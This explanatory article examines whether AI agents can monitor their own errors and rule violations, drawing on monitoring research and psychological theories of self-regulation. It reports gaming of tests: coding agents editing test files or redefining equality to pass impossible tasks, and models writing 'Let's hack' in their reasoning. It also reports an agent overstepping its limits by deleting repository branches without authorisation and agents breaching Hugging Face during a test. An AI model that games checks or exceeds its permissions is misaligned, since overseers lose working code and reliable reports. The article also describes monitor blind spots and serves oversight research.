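# Self-monitoring in AI systems: can a model detect its own errors and rule violations?

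## What self-monitoring is and how an early warning is scored

An AI system monitors itself when it, or a copy of it, checks its own reasoning or actions against a standard such as a goal, a rule or a correct answer. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models (programs that produce text piece by piece) that can also run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Thousands of agents do more than people can read, so developers have software review much of it, sometimes using the same model that did the work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

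Self-monitoring may add little, because the model reviews its work with the same training and often in the same conversation. A separate reviewer may know something the model did not, or may not make the same mistake. Self-review might still help, as rereading helps a writer who proofreads alone, but how much it helps has to be measured.

### A coding agent and a failing test

A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The project contains a test, a short program that checks whether the code produces the right output, and the test is failing. The agent changes the test's expected output to match what the broken code produces. The test now passes, but the bug is still there.

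Agents cheat on tests often enough that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, to measure it. They took tasks from existing coding benchmarks and altered a test so that it contradicted the written description, which left no honest way to pass. They also told the agents not to modify the tests and to give the description priority. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, still "passed" 54% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler tricks, such as redefining equality inside the program so that every comparison came out true. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that models increasingly cheat on tests, though results are mixed on whether more capable models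 do it more often. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task.

The story has four parts, which come from psychological models of self-regulation. The monitored process is the agent's reasoning and edits. The monitor is whatever checks them. The standard is the rule against changing the tests or, more broadly, the programmer's wish for code that works. The response is what happens after an alarm.

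The monitor can be very simple. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used one detector that only checks whether the test files have changed. It would catch the agent in the story but miss the one that redefines equality. They also tried a language model as a judge, which was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

The standards an agent is given and the responses available to it matter as much as the monitor does. On a simpler set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, each cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest wordings of the instructions, even though both wordings banned changes to the tests. Under the strictest wording, which told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents on the harder tasks flag an error in the task for a human and quit. GPT-5's cheating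 fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent that raises such a flag is monitoring itself, and its response is to call a human.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor that sees only actions can detect the edit only when it happens. Current models often allow an earlier check because they write before they act. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why this text can be informative. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which processes each piece of text upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written text,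 which serves as working memory.

A model can do shorter reasoning inside the network without writing it down, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is behaving well. But models have often stated their intentions openly. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. Faithfulness (whether the text states what actually drove the answer) is a separate property, because a chain of thought can omit a good deal and still reveal misbehavior.

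A monitor should look for different things depending on whether the agent has made an error or broken a rule. An error is a wrong step towards the right goal, such as misdiagnosing a bug and rewriting a function that was fine. The monitor can catch it only by knowing something about the code that the agent got wrong. A rule violation is a competent step that breaks a rule, such as editing the test so that it passes. To catch that, the monitor needs the rule and a clear view of the action. An agent's stated confidence may hint at an error, but it is a poor guide to violations, because an agent that has just rewritten the test has good reason to expect it to pass.

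Some cases are both errors and rule violations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and, as a result, deleted branches of a shared code repository without authorisation.

### Who does the checking

The same patch (a proposed change to the code) can go to several different monitors. In rough order of growing separation from the agent, they are:

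1. The agent in the same turn. It writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
2. The agent in a later turn. The patch sits in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks for a rating.
3. A fresh copy. The same model receives the patch in a new conversation, as a proposal from nobody in particular.
4. A different model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.
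5. A probe, a small classifier that developers train to read some property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity.

The first three count as self-monitoring because the model that produced the patch also judges it. The last three are separate monitors because none of them is the instance that did the work. A fresh copy fits both groups because it has the same weights (the numbers set by training) but none of the conversation. The probe's place at the end of the list is also debatable, because it doesn't use the agent's judgement but everything it reads comes from inside the agent.

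Developers combine these arrangements. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, then adds a reviewer model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking an agent follow-up questions and passing its new reasoning to a separate monitor made the agent easier to monitor.

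### Lead time

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the chain of thought first mentions changing the test. Blocking the edit then takes almost no work. If the alarm comes after the edit, someone has to restore the file and recheck whatever the agent built on the false pass. If it comes after the programmer has shipped the software, customers have the bug. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, can't be undone, so a late alarm can only record the damage. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they do harm as a core approach to oversight.

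Getting a warning a day earlier can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day earlier. That monitor was not running at the time, so the estimate is a reconstruction.

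### Hits, false alarms and base rates

The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating, the hit rate was 86–89% on short programming puzzles and 42–65% on larger software tasks. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that set off the alarm. Precision, the number that people who answer alarms notice most, is the share of alarms that are right.

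Precision depends heavily on how common bad actions are. Take an agent that performs 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad, and a monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of 575 alarms, 80 are right, or about 14%. Good actions outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so a small slice of the good ones swamps the hits. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b* (the share of actions that are bad),

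precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which model-based classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. By Anthropic's figures, which the website gu-log (2026) reproduces, the first stage raised false alarms on 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of known overeager ones. The full system cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 1% of all actions were bad, about 10% of the first stage's alarms would be correct, compared with about 68% of the full system's. If only one in a thousand were bad, the full system's precision would drop to about 17% with no change in the monitor. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 examples, which give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

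How much precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again. Claude Code's auto mode works somewhat like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer route after a block or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

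The meaning of a rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. A 5% false-alarm rate per action gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 unrelated good actions. *AgentForesight* (2026), which audits runs by teams of agents as they unfold, measures per run and reports 4 false alarms in 169 safe runs, or 2.4%.

### AUROC, calibration and the price of being early

Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold brings more hits but also more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC: the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case as more suspect than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a monitor can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. The monitor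 in the worked example would have an AUROC of about 0.96 if its scores for good and bad cases followed bell curves of equal width, even though 86% of its alarms are false.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs went on to succeed. A poorly calibrated model can still have a good AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. At the end of the runs, the agents were still far too confident, but their confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85.

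Halfway through a run, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. An alarm whenever confidence fell below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but its precision was only 0.64. Because 62% of all runs failed, an alarm on every run would have done nearly as well. They attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction, since confidence in an abandoned line of search has little bearing on the final answer. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line. The halfway AUROC for three models was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78, in command-line tasks, where each command can alter files and changing direction is harder.

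*TRACER* (2026) records the first step at which a risk score crosses its threshold. In one set of retail dialogues, it flagged 72% of failures within the first fifth of the run. That figure counts only failed runs, and a low enough threshold would flag every failure at the first step, so it means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The method in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) either raises the alarm or waits for more evidence at each turn, and the user sets how much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning.

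A monitor can also get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks, which fail more often, even if it detects nothing about the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) controls for this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

The source of the test cases can also distort a self-monitor's score. A test is on-policy when the model judges actions it has just produced, and off-policy when the actions come from elsewhere. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches. When models rated their own patches in a fresh context, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Both of those formats scored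 0.99 off-policy. A developer who tests a self-monitor on patches from elsewhere will therefore set the threshold for a more accurate monitor than the one deployed.

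## Standards, monitoring and response in models of self-regulation

A developer can see from a low hit rate that a check is failing, but not why. The developer may have written the wrong rule, the monitor may cover too little of the work, or its warnings may not change anything. Psychologists distinguished between these possibilities long before coding agents existed, because people break diets and promises for similar reasons. They call the subject self-regulation, the ways people change their own behaviour to fit a standard.

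### The feedback loop

The best-known model borrows from control engineering. Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Principles of Feedback Control*, start from the negative feedback loop, which has four elements: an input function, a reference value, a comparator and an output function. In a thermostat, the input function is the sensor that measures the room's temperature, and the reference value is the temperature set on the dial. If the room is at 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the comparator computes the three-degree difference and the output function turns on the heating. The cycle repeats until the room reaches 20 degrees.

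The heating closes the gap indirectly, by warming the room and so changing the reading. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* describes such a loop as controlling its perception, because its function is to make the reading match the reference value. A warm hand over the sensor will therefore turn off the heating even if the room is cold.

A software test works in much the same way. The code's actual output is the input, the expected output in the test file is the reference value, an equality check is the comparator, and the agent's edits are the output function. An honest agent edits the code until its output matches the expected output. The agent in the earlier example changed the expected output instead, which is like turning the dial down to 17. OpenAI's models broke the comparator when they redefined equality. Hard-coding the right answer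 for the one input under test is like putting a hand over the sensor. All of these edits close the measured gap, so the test passes.

Detecting cheating requires another loop, which takes the agent's edits as input and uses the rule against cheating as its reference value. *Social influence and external feedback control in humans* distinguishes loops that approach a goal from loops that keep away from an "anti-goal". If passing a test is the goal and doctoring it is the anti-goal, a single edit can do both, and a monitor that tracks only the goal will then report success.

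### Baumeister's components

The loop does not explain how a person manages to act on the gap, and Baumeister, Schmeichel and Vohs, in *Self-Regulation and the Executive Function*, complain that feedback theorists were vague about this. They list three components of self-regulation: commitment to standards, monitoring, and the capacity to change a response, usually by overriding an impulse and doing something else. A person needs all three, so a fault in any one can cause failure. Vague or conflicting standards cause trouble. For example, children whose parents disagree about how they should behave are far less likely to learn to behave properly.

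Commitment also depends on motivation, which later versions of the theory add as a fourth component. A dieter may know the diet and be able to refuse the cake, but not care at that moment about losing weight. *The Counteractive Effect of Self-Regulation-Based Interventions on Prior Mental Exertion* (Sun, Soh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the four components with a footballer who wants to stop losing his temper at referees. That wish is the standard. He has to notice his anger rising (monitoring) and hold it in (strength), and the threat of a suspension gives him a reason to do so (motivation). In a language model, the nearest equivalent to motivation is how strongly training has tied its behaviour to one standard rather than another. Training may reinforce both obeying the user's rules and making tests pass, and the habit of passing tests may be stronger.

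In Baumeister's theory, monitoring includes watching for the situations and thoughts that come before a breach of a standard, so that a person can change course early. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of people who learn which situations make them anxious and then prepare for them or avoid them. They also think refusing the first sip is probably easier than stopping after a couple.

In the coding example, the warning thought is the first mention of changing the test. The warning situation comes earlier, when the test turns out to contradict the written description. Raising the alarm then gives the most lead time, but it will also cause more false alarms, since many agents that meet a flawed test will just report it. The agent hasn't yet broken the rule against editing tests, so the monitor also needs a separate standard, such as "stop when the test and the description disagree".

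Psychologists call a plan of the form "as soon as situation Y occurs, I will do X" an implementation intention. Sun and colleagues found one trial of such plans, in which people who had made them after a tiring task did better on the next task. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* had the same form, and they almost ended GPT-5's cheating.

### Noticing and acting

People can notice a problem without acting on it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) allows for this in its account of how people judge their own memories. It distinguishes an object level, which does the learning and remembering, from a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions back down to start, continue or stop an action. Control brings back no information by itself, so a system can have control without monitoring.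 It can also have monitoring without control, which would describe a language model that writes "this breaks the rule" and then breaks it. Researchers have since tested language models for this split.

Self-regulation can also fail when control works properly but monitoring is inaccurate. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied a list of items for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure they would get every one right. They later recalled only 49%. The standard was clear, but people stopped studying far too soon. Nelson and Narens suspect that people sometimes judge what they have learned by what is still in short-term memory. Their early results suggested that judgments made after a short delay were more accurate. They leave open how much motivation mattered, and boredom could also explain why people stopped early.

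The delay result resembles one from Khullar and colleagues, whose models rated their own patches more accurately in a fresh context than straight after writing them, but there is no evidence that the cause is the same. It is safer to apply Nelson and Narens's approach to introspection to models. They treat a person as an imperfect measuring device and study what it distorts, as someone in optics would study a telescope. A developer can treat a model's reports on its own work the same way. The reports may be useful even if they are often wrong, provided that somebody has measured how often. Good results on one kind of self-judgement may not extend to another. In people, predictions of how hard something will be to learn, whether they will remember it, and whether they know something they can't currently recall are not highly correlated.

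### Keeping the standard apart from the monitor

A comparator needs a reference value *r* and a reading *p* that can differ, because the loop acts on the gap *r* − *p*. If a monitor takes its reference value from the reading, *r* always equals *p* and the gap is always zero. A thermostat whose dial followed the room's temperature would never turn on the heating, even if its sensor were accurate.

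Reviewers can make this mistake without any intent to cheat. A reviewer that receives a patch but not the bug report might infer the purpose of the change from the code, then check whether the code serves that purpose. The code passes because the reviewer derived the standard from it. The standard and the monitor can be in the same place, as a thermostat's dial and sensor are, but the monitor's reading must not be able to change the standard.

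Keeping the parts distinct also helps a developer find the fault. Suppose the agent has changed the expected output and nothing has stopped it. One possibility is that it had the wrong standard. If the project's instructions require only that all tests pass, a monitor can detect the edit, compare it correctly with the instructions and find no violation. Somebody then has to rewrite the instructions, because any additional monitors would apply the same ones.

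Even with the right rule, the monitor may still be unable to detect the edit. A reviewer that receives only the agent's closing summary and the test results will see a reported fix and passing tests. In that case, the developer has to give the monitor access to more information.

A monitor can also see both the rule and the edit but compare them wrongly, perhaps because it accepts the agent's comment that the old expected value was out of date. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own recent work less accurately. This looks like the same kind of fault, because the models could see their patches in full and the standard stayed the same. Showing such a monitor more of the code may do little, but moving the judgement to a fresh context helped in that study.

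Lastly, the monitor may work correctly, but the edit may still go through because no response follows. The alarm may go into a log that nobody reads, or the agent may have no permitted way to stop. A missing response probably explains much of GPT-5's cheating, which fell sharply when Zhong and colleagues let it flag a faulty task and quit. The same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests a fault elsewhere.

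All four faults look the same from the outside, because in each case the agent changes a test and no alarm has any effect. Questioning the agent afterwards can narrow down which fault occurred. Psychologists use the term goal neglect for cases where people disregard a goal while they work but can state it when asked. If an agent can state the rule, that shows only that it knows the rule. If it also agrees that its edit broke the rule, then it had the standard and was able to make the comparison, so it either didn't make the comparison in time or didn't act on the result.

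### Evidence from people

To test whether monitoring matters by itself, researchers have to change what people monitor without changing their abilities or goals. Wan and Sternthal tried this with a clock in *Regulating the Effects of Depletion through Monitoring*. They started from ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control on one task leaves people less able to exert it on the next. Fifty students crossed out the letter "e" on a page of meaningless text. Some crossed out every "e", while others had to skip any "e" near another vowel, which meant repeatedly holding back. All the students then tried a sliding-number puzzle, which they didn't know was unsolvable, and could quit at any time.

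Without a clock, students who had done the harder letter task gave up after 6.3 minutes on average, compared with 13.9 minutes for the others. With a clock on the screen showing how long they had spent, the averages were 12.5 and 11.8 minutes, and the depletion effect was gone. Wan and Sternthal argue that depleted people attend to how much effort they are making and stop comparing their performance with their own standard, and that the clock prompts them to make the comparison again.

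A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the clock merely encouraged people. An accurate clock again removed the effect, but one that ran fast did not, and students who used the fast clock after the harder letter task quit the puzzle after 5.3 minutes. The information on the clock therefore seems to have mattered. Without a clock, students who had done the harder task overestimated their time on the puzzle by 63%.

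The result fits the theory only loosely, though. The fast clock showed 15 seconds for every 11 that passed. People who quit when the clock showed their usual time would have stopped about a quarter sooner than with an accurate clock, but the participants quit in less than half the time. With only 13 or 14 people in each group, the discrepancy may just be noise. Persistence is also an odd measure of success on a puzzle that nobody can solve, just as a coding agent with an impossible test does better to quit early and explain why.

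Few other experiments isolate monitoring. Sun and colleagues searched for randomised trials of ways to counter mental exertion and included 39 publications. Only two of these changed monitoring. One was the clock study, and in the other, people on exercise bikes did more total work when they could see their heart rate. Most of the rest tried to build up or restore people's strength.

Alcohol provides indirect evidence that monitoring matters for self-control. Baumeister and colleagues link it to nearly every kind of self-control failure and think the most likely reason is that it reduces self-awareness. Drinkers lose track of how much they have drunk and so drink more. The researchers propose requiring bartenders to leave empty glasses on the table until the customer goes home, which would change only the monitoring. But alcohol has many other effects on the brain, so the pattern can't show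 that reduced monitoring causes the failures.

Experiments on false beliefs give clearer evidence, because they change only what people think they have done. Baumeister and colleagues describe problem drinkers who were prone to binge after being wrongly led to believe they had drunk alcohol, while others who had drunk it unknowingly kept their restraint. Dieters overate after eating ice cream but not after eating salad, even when the salad had twice the calories. People were responding to the breach they perceived, as the feedback-loop model predicts. In these cases, perceiving a breach also made matters worse, because people who thought they had already failed gave up trying.

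### Ego depletion and its replication

Wan and Sternthal's result depends on ego depletion, which has had serious problems with replication. A 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) found the effect robust. In 2013, Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same data and argued that the true effect might be zero. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, replied that about a hundred more studies had since confirmed the effect, and that if it were not real, chance should have produced as many results in the opposite direction. This reply is weak if researchers are more likely to publish the results they expect, although Baumeister and Vohs think journals would have readily published opposite results. Replications across 23 laboratories in 2016 and 36 in 2021 found effects close to zero.

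Baumeister and Vohs had already dropped the idea that the brain runs out of fuel. In their revised model, a "central governor" reduces effort long before energy runs low. It can't measure how much energy is left, so it relies on rough signs of how much the body has used. Depletion in this model is partly a monitoring problem, because the governor responds to an inaccurate reading.

The distinction between standards and monitoring doesn't depend on depletion. It comes from feedback theory, which psychologists were using well before the first depletion experiments, and it applies even to thermostats, which don't get tired. The doubts about depletion do undermine the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply. They also largely undermine the clock experiments, because if depletion isn't real, there was no depletion for the clock to remove. The memory experiment and the false-belief experiments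 don't rely on depletion, so they are better evidence that a faulty reading can spoil self-regulation even when the standard is clear.

### Muraven's proposal for an AI agent

Mark Muraven, who ran some of the early depletion experiments with Baumeister, proposes modeling an AI agent on people in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017). The agent would have many feedback loops arranged in a hierarchy. Designers would specify a few top-level goals that serve human welfare, and the agent would find more concrete goals that fulfil them.

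Muraven wants the top-level goals to conflict. In people, for example, the need to survive limits the risks that the wish to feel competent encourages. An agent that has to balance several goals should be less likely to pursue one to absurd lengths, as an AI does in the thought experiment where it sacrifices everything else to making paperclips. Signals about the rate of progress would play the role that emotions have in people. The agent would also have goal fatigue, meaning that the longer it pursued one goal, the less able it would be to suppress the others, until it switched.

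Muraven offers a sketch, with no working agent or experiment. Goal fatigue is based on depletion research, but an engineer could program fatigue into an agent whether or not people have it. The effect on rules is a bigger concern. An agent that refrains from editing a test is suppressing an easy route to its goal, and in this design suppression weakens with time. The agent that had struggled longest with a failing test would therefore be the most likely to edit it. Muraven allows an important goal to hold off fatigue, at least temporarily, but a designer would probably have to exempt the rules from fatigue altogether.

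Muraven also expects competing goals to correct a badly specified goal in the long run. That might be acceptable if the goal only wastes time, but it comes too late if an agent has deleted someone's files. His requirements for the feedback system are more useful. He wants signals that the agent can't easily ignore, alter or replace, and he compares tampering with them to drug use. A coding agent that can rewrite its own tests fails that requirement, and he doesn't explain how to meet it.

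### What serves as the standard in current systems

A coding agent works under several standards at once. Tests are the most exact. They are programs, so the comparison between the agent's work and the standard happens outside the model, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. The task description and the project's rules cover more, but they are text in the conversation, which the model has to interpret. The documents that developers publish about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are broader still. They contain some firm prohibitions but leave much to judgement, including how to weigh one person's instructions against another's.

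Developers train models to follow these documents. Unless the text is also in the conversation, an agent working on a task relies on whatever version of it training has left in its weights. Nobody can check that version simply by reading it, as they can with the published text.

When a model reviews its own work, the same weights encode both the standard and the monitor. Suppose training has left a model treating any change to an "outdated" test as routine maintenance. It will make the edit as the agent and approve it as the reviewer. It may see all the code and reason soundly, but it applies the wrong standard both times. Further training can make this worse. If a developer rewards the model for passing tests, training changes the weights that both produce and judge the edits. The standard may then shift along with the behaviour, so that alarms stay rare while the behaviour deteriorates.

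Self-monitoring can still be useful when the monitor and the agent share weights. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested had a workable standard for correct code but had trouble applying it to work they had just done. A developer can check for the same problem with a rule by comparing the agent's verdict on an edit with a fresh copy's. If the copy rejects an edit that the agent approved, the model probably learned the right standard and the agent misapplied it. If both approve an edit that people regard as cheating, the standard itself may be wrong, and asking the model whether it has understood the rule would be circular.

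The developer then needs part of the standard to be something the model can't change. For code, this can be a set of tests that the agent can run but not edit. For a written rule, it can be a fixed set of cases that people have already judged. If the model judges those cases differently after a round of training, it is applying a different version of the rule, even if the published text is the same.

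## Theoretical arguments about independence and circularity

If a model judges an answer with exactly the evidence and reasoning that produced it, it will approve the answer every time. Few real self-checks are that extreme, so it matters how much a monitor's evidence or reasoning must differ from the original before it can find a fault. Psychologists have studied this with mathematical models of confidence. Philosophers have argued for much longer about the related question of whether anyone can use a faculty such as memory to show that memory is reliable.

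### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how people judge their own decisions. In each, a person sees something move left or right and reports the direction. The true direction, *d*, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The brain produces a noisy reading of it, *x*, normally distributed around *d* with standard deviation σ. The person answers "right" (*a* = 1) if *x* is above zero and "left" (*a* = −1) otherwise. Confidence, *z*, is the probability that the answer is correct, given the information the person has.

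In the first-order model, one reading both decides and judges. If left and right are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(*d* = 1 | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*/σ²)).

This is above 50% whenever *x* is above zero, which is also when the person answers "right". The same holds in reverse for "left", so confidence is

*z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|*x*|/σ²)),

which can't fall below 50%. Suppose the movement is to the left but noise produces a reading of 0.05. With σ = 1, the person wrongly answers "right" with a confidence of 52.5%. They can be unsure, but they can't conclude that they are wrong, because any reading that favoured "left" would have made them answer "left". A first-order monitor can still be useful, since it can rank its answers from shaky to firm and ask for help with the shaky ones.

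The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice. The judgement uses *y* = *x* + *x*′, where *x*′ is a second reading with the same amount of noise, and confidence becomes

*z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ay*/σ²)).

If *x* was 0.5, the person answered "right". If *x*′ is then −1, *y* is −0.5 and confidence in "right" drops to 27%, so the person now thinks the answer was probably wrong.

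People do seem to correct themselves this way. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment in which people watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards one of two targets to show the dots' direction. They sometimes changed course on the way, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the reverse. The dots vanished once the hand began to move, so people must still have been processing what they had already seen.

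In the second-order model, the decision and the judgement use different readings, *x* and *y*. Fleming and Daw introduce it with two people, an actor who sees *x* and chooses, and a rater who sees *y* and the actor's choice but not *x*. Both readings centre on the true direction. Each has its own noise, and the correlation ρ describes how far their noise overlaps. The rater combines two pieces of evidence:

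P(*d* | *y*, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *y*) × P(*a* | *y*, *d*).

Suppose both readings have a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0. The actor chooses "right" and the rater's reading is −1. That reading alone gives "right" a probability of 11.9% and "left" 88.1%. But an actor with this much noise is correct 84.1% of the time, so the choice is evidence too:

- Right: 0.119 × 0.841 = 0.100
- Left: 0.881 × 0.159 = 0.140

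The rater's confidence in the choice is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.140), or about 42%. That is slightly below half, so the rater has detected a probable error.

Given the same reading, an error is less likely if the actor is better. Halving the noise in *x* makes the actor correct 98% of the time. A rater who knows this and again sees −1 should be 85% confident that the actor was right. A reviewer of a very capable agent therefore needs stronger evidence before flagging an error.

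Fleming and Daw propose that people judge themselves much as they judge another actor. Their model predicts that confidence will track accuracy better if people choose before they rate their confidence, because they can use the choice itself as evidence. After developing their simulations, Fleming and Daw learned of an anagram experiment that found this effect. People's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when they decided whether a word solved an anagram before rating their confidence than when they rated first.

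### When the two readings overlap

A rater whose reading is as noisy as the actor's can catch many of the actor's errors if the noise in the two readings is uncorrelated. In the second-order model with unit noise and ρ = 0, the rater's confidence is below 50% for about 57% of the actor's errors. This share falls to about 30% at ρ = 0.6 and 13% at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the readings are identical, so the first-order model applies and the rater detects no errors. The rater's reading is equally accurate at every value of ρ, so the decline is due entirely to the correlation.

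This result depends on how the rater forms a judgement. In the stochastic detection and retrieval model, a rival account of confidence in memory, a higher ρ makes people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People in this model compare their second sample with fixed cut-offs, so when that sample correlates more strongly with the first, it also correlates more strongly with success. Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments could test the two predictions against each other.

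A rater can also be wrong about ρ. Suppose the actor's reading is 1, and the rater gets the same reading but believes it is independent. The true probability that the actor is right is 88%, but the rater estimates 98% because it treats the actor's choice as additional evidence and so counts one reading twice. A developer makes the same mistake by treating an agent's answer and its self-review as two independent opinions.

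These equations describe an ideal observer choosing between two options, so we should not expect them to fit a language model reviewing a patch exactly. They suggest why Khullar and colleagues found that models were better at judging their own patches in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation may carry the agent's misreading into the review, which would raise ρ. A preference for work that the model recognises as its own would also explain the result. Error detection depends on whether the review draws on anything separate from what produced the answer, such as the confidence signals that researchers have found inside some models.

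### The arithmetic of shared errors

A simpler calculation shows how much overlap weakens monitoring. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its actions and a monitor misses 20% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of actions are errors that the monitor misses.

Now suppose that half the errors are shared, meaning that whatever caused the error also makes the monitor miss it. For example, the agent and the monitor might misunderstand what a function is for in the same way. These missed errors make up 5% of actions. The monitor also misses a fifth of the other half, which adds 1%, so undetected errors make up 6% of actions in total.

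Running the check again helps only with the errors that aren't shared. If *e* is the error rate, *s* the shared fraction and *m* the miss rate for the rest, the share of actions that slip through *n* checks is

*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*mⁿ*].

| Checks | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |
| Limit | 0% | 5% |

The first column is optimistic because it assumes that repeated checks miss errors independently. The 5% limit in the second column holds even under that assumption. Each added check also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good actions, independently of the others, three checks flag about 14% of them at least once.

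The limit assumes that the monitor always misses shared errors. If each check instead has a 5% chance of flagging a shared error, ten checks will flag about 40% of them. But if each check also has a 5% chance of flagging a good action, ten checks will flag about 40% of those too, so the monitor detects shared errors no better than random alarms would.

A developer can estimate the shared fraction by measuring the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own errors and on errors from elsewhere. In the example, these rates are 60% and 20%. If errors from elsewhere are just as hard to spot and have no causes in common with the monitor's misses, the shared fraction is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or one half. A developer who measured only the 20% rate would expect 2% of actions to be undetected errors, but the actual figure would be 6%. Using a different model as the monitor may lower the shared fraction,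 but probably not to zero, since different models also make some of the same errors.

### The second copy of the newspaper

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers a person who checks one memory against another. Unsure when a train leaves, they try to picture the page of the timetable. If nothing can test the mental picture, it can't confirm the memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* treats this section as part of his argument against the idea of a private language. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises the point as the need to appeal to something independent, and gives Wittgenstein's comparison with buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

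Sampling a language model several times can expose a slip that occurs in one sample but not in the others, while an error learned in training is likely to appear in all of them. Similarly, a second copy of a newspaper can show a word that is smudged in the first, but it can't reveal that the reporter got the story wrong, because every copy carries the same story.

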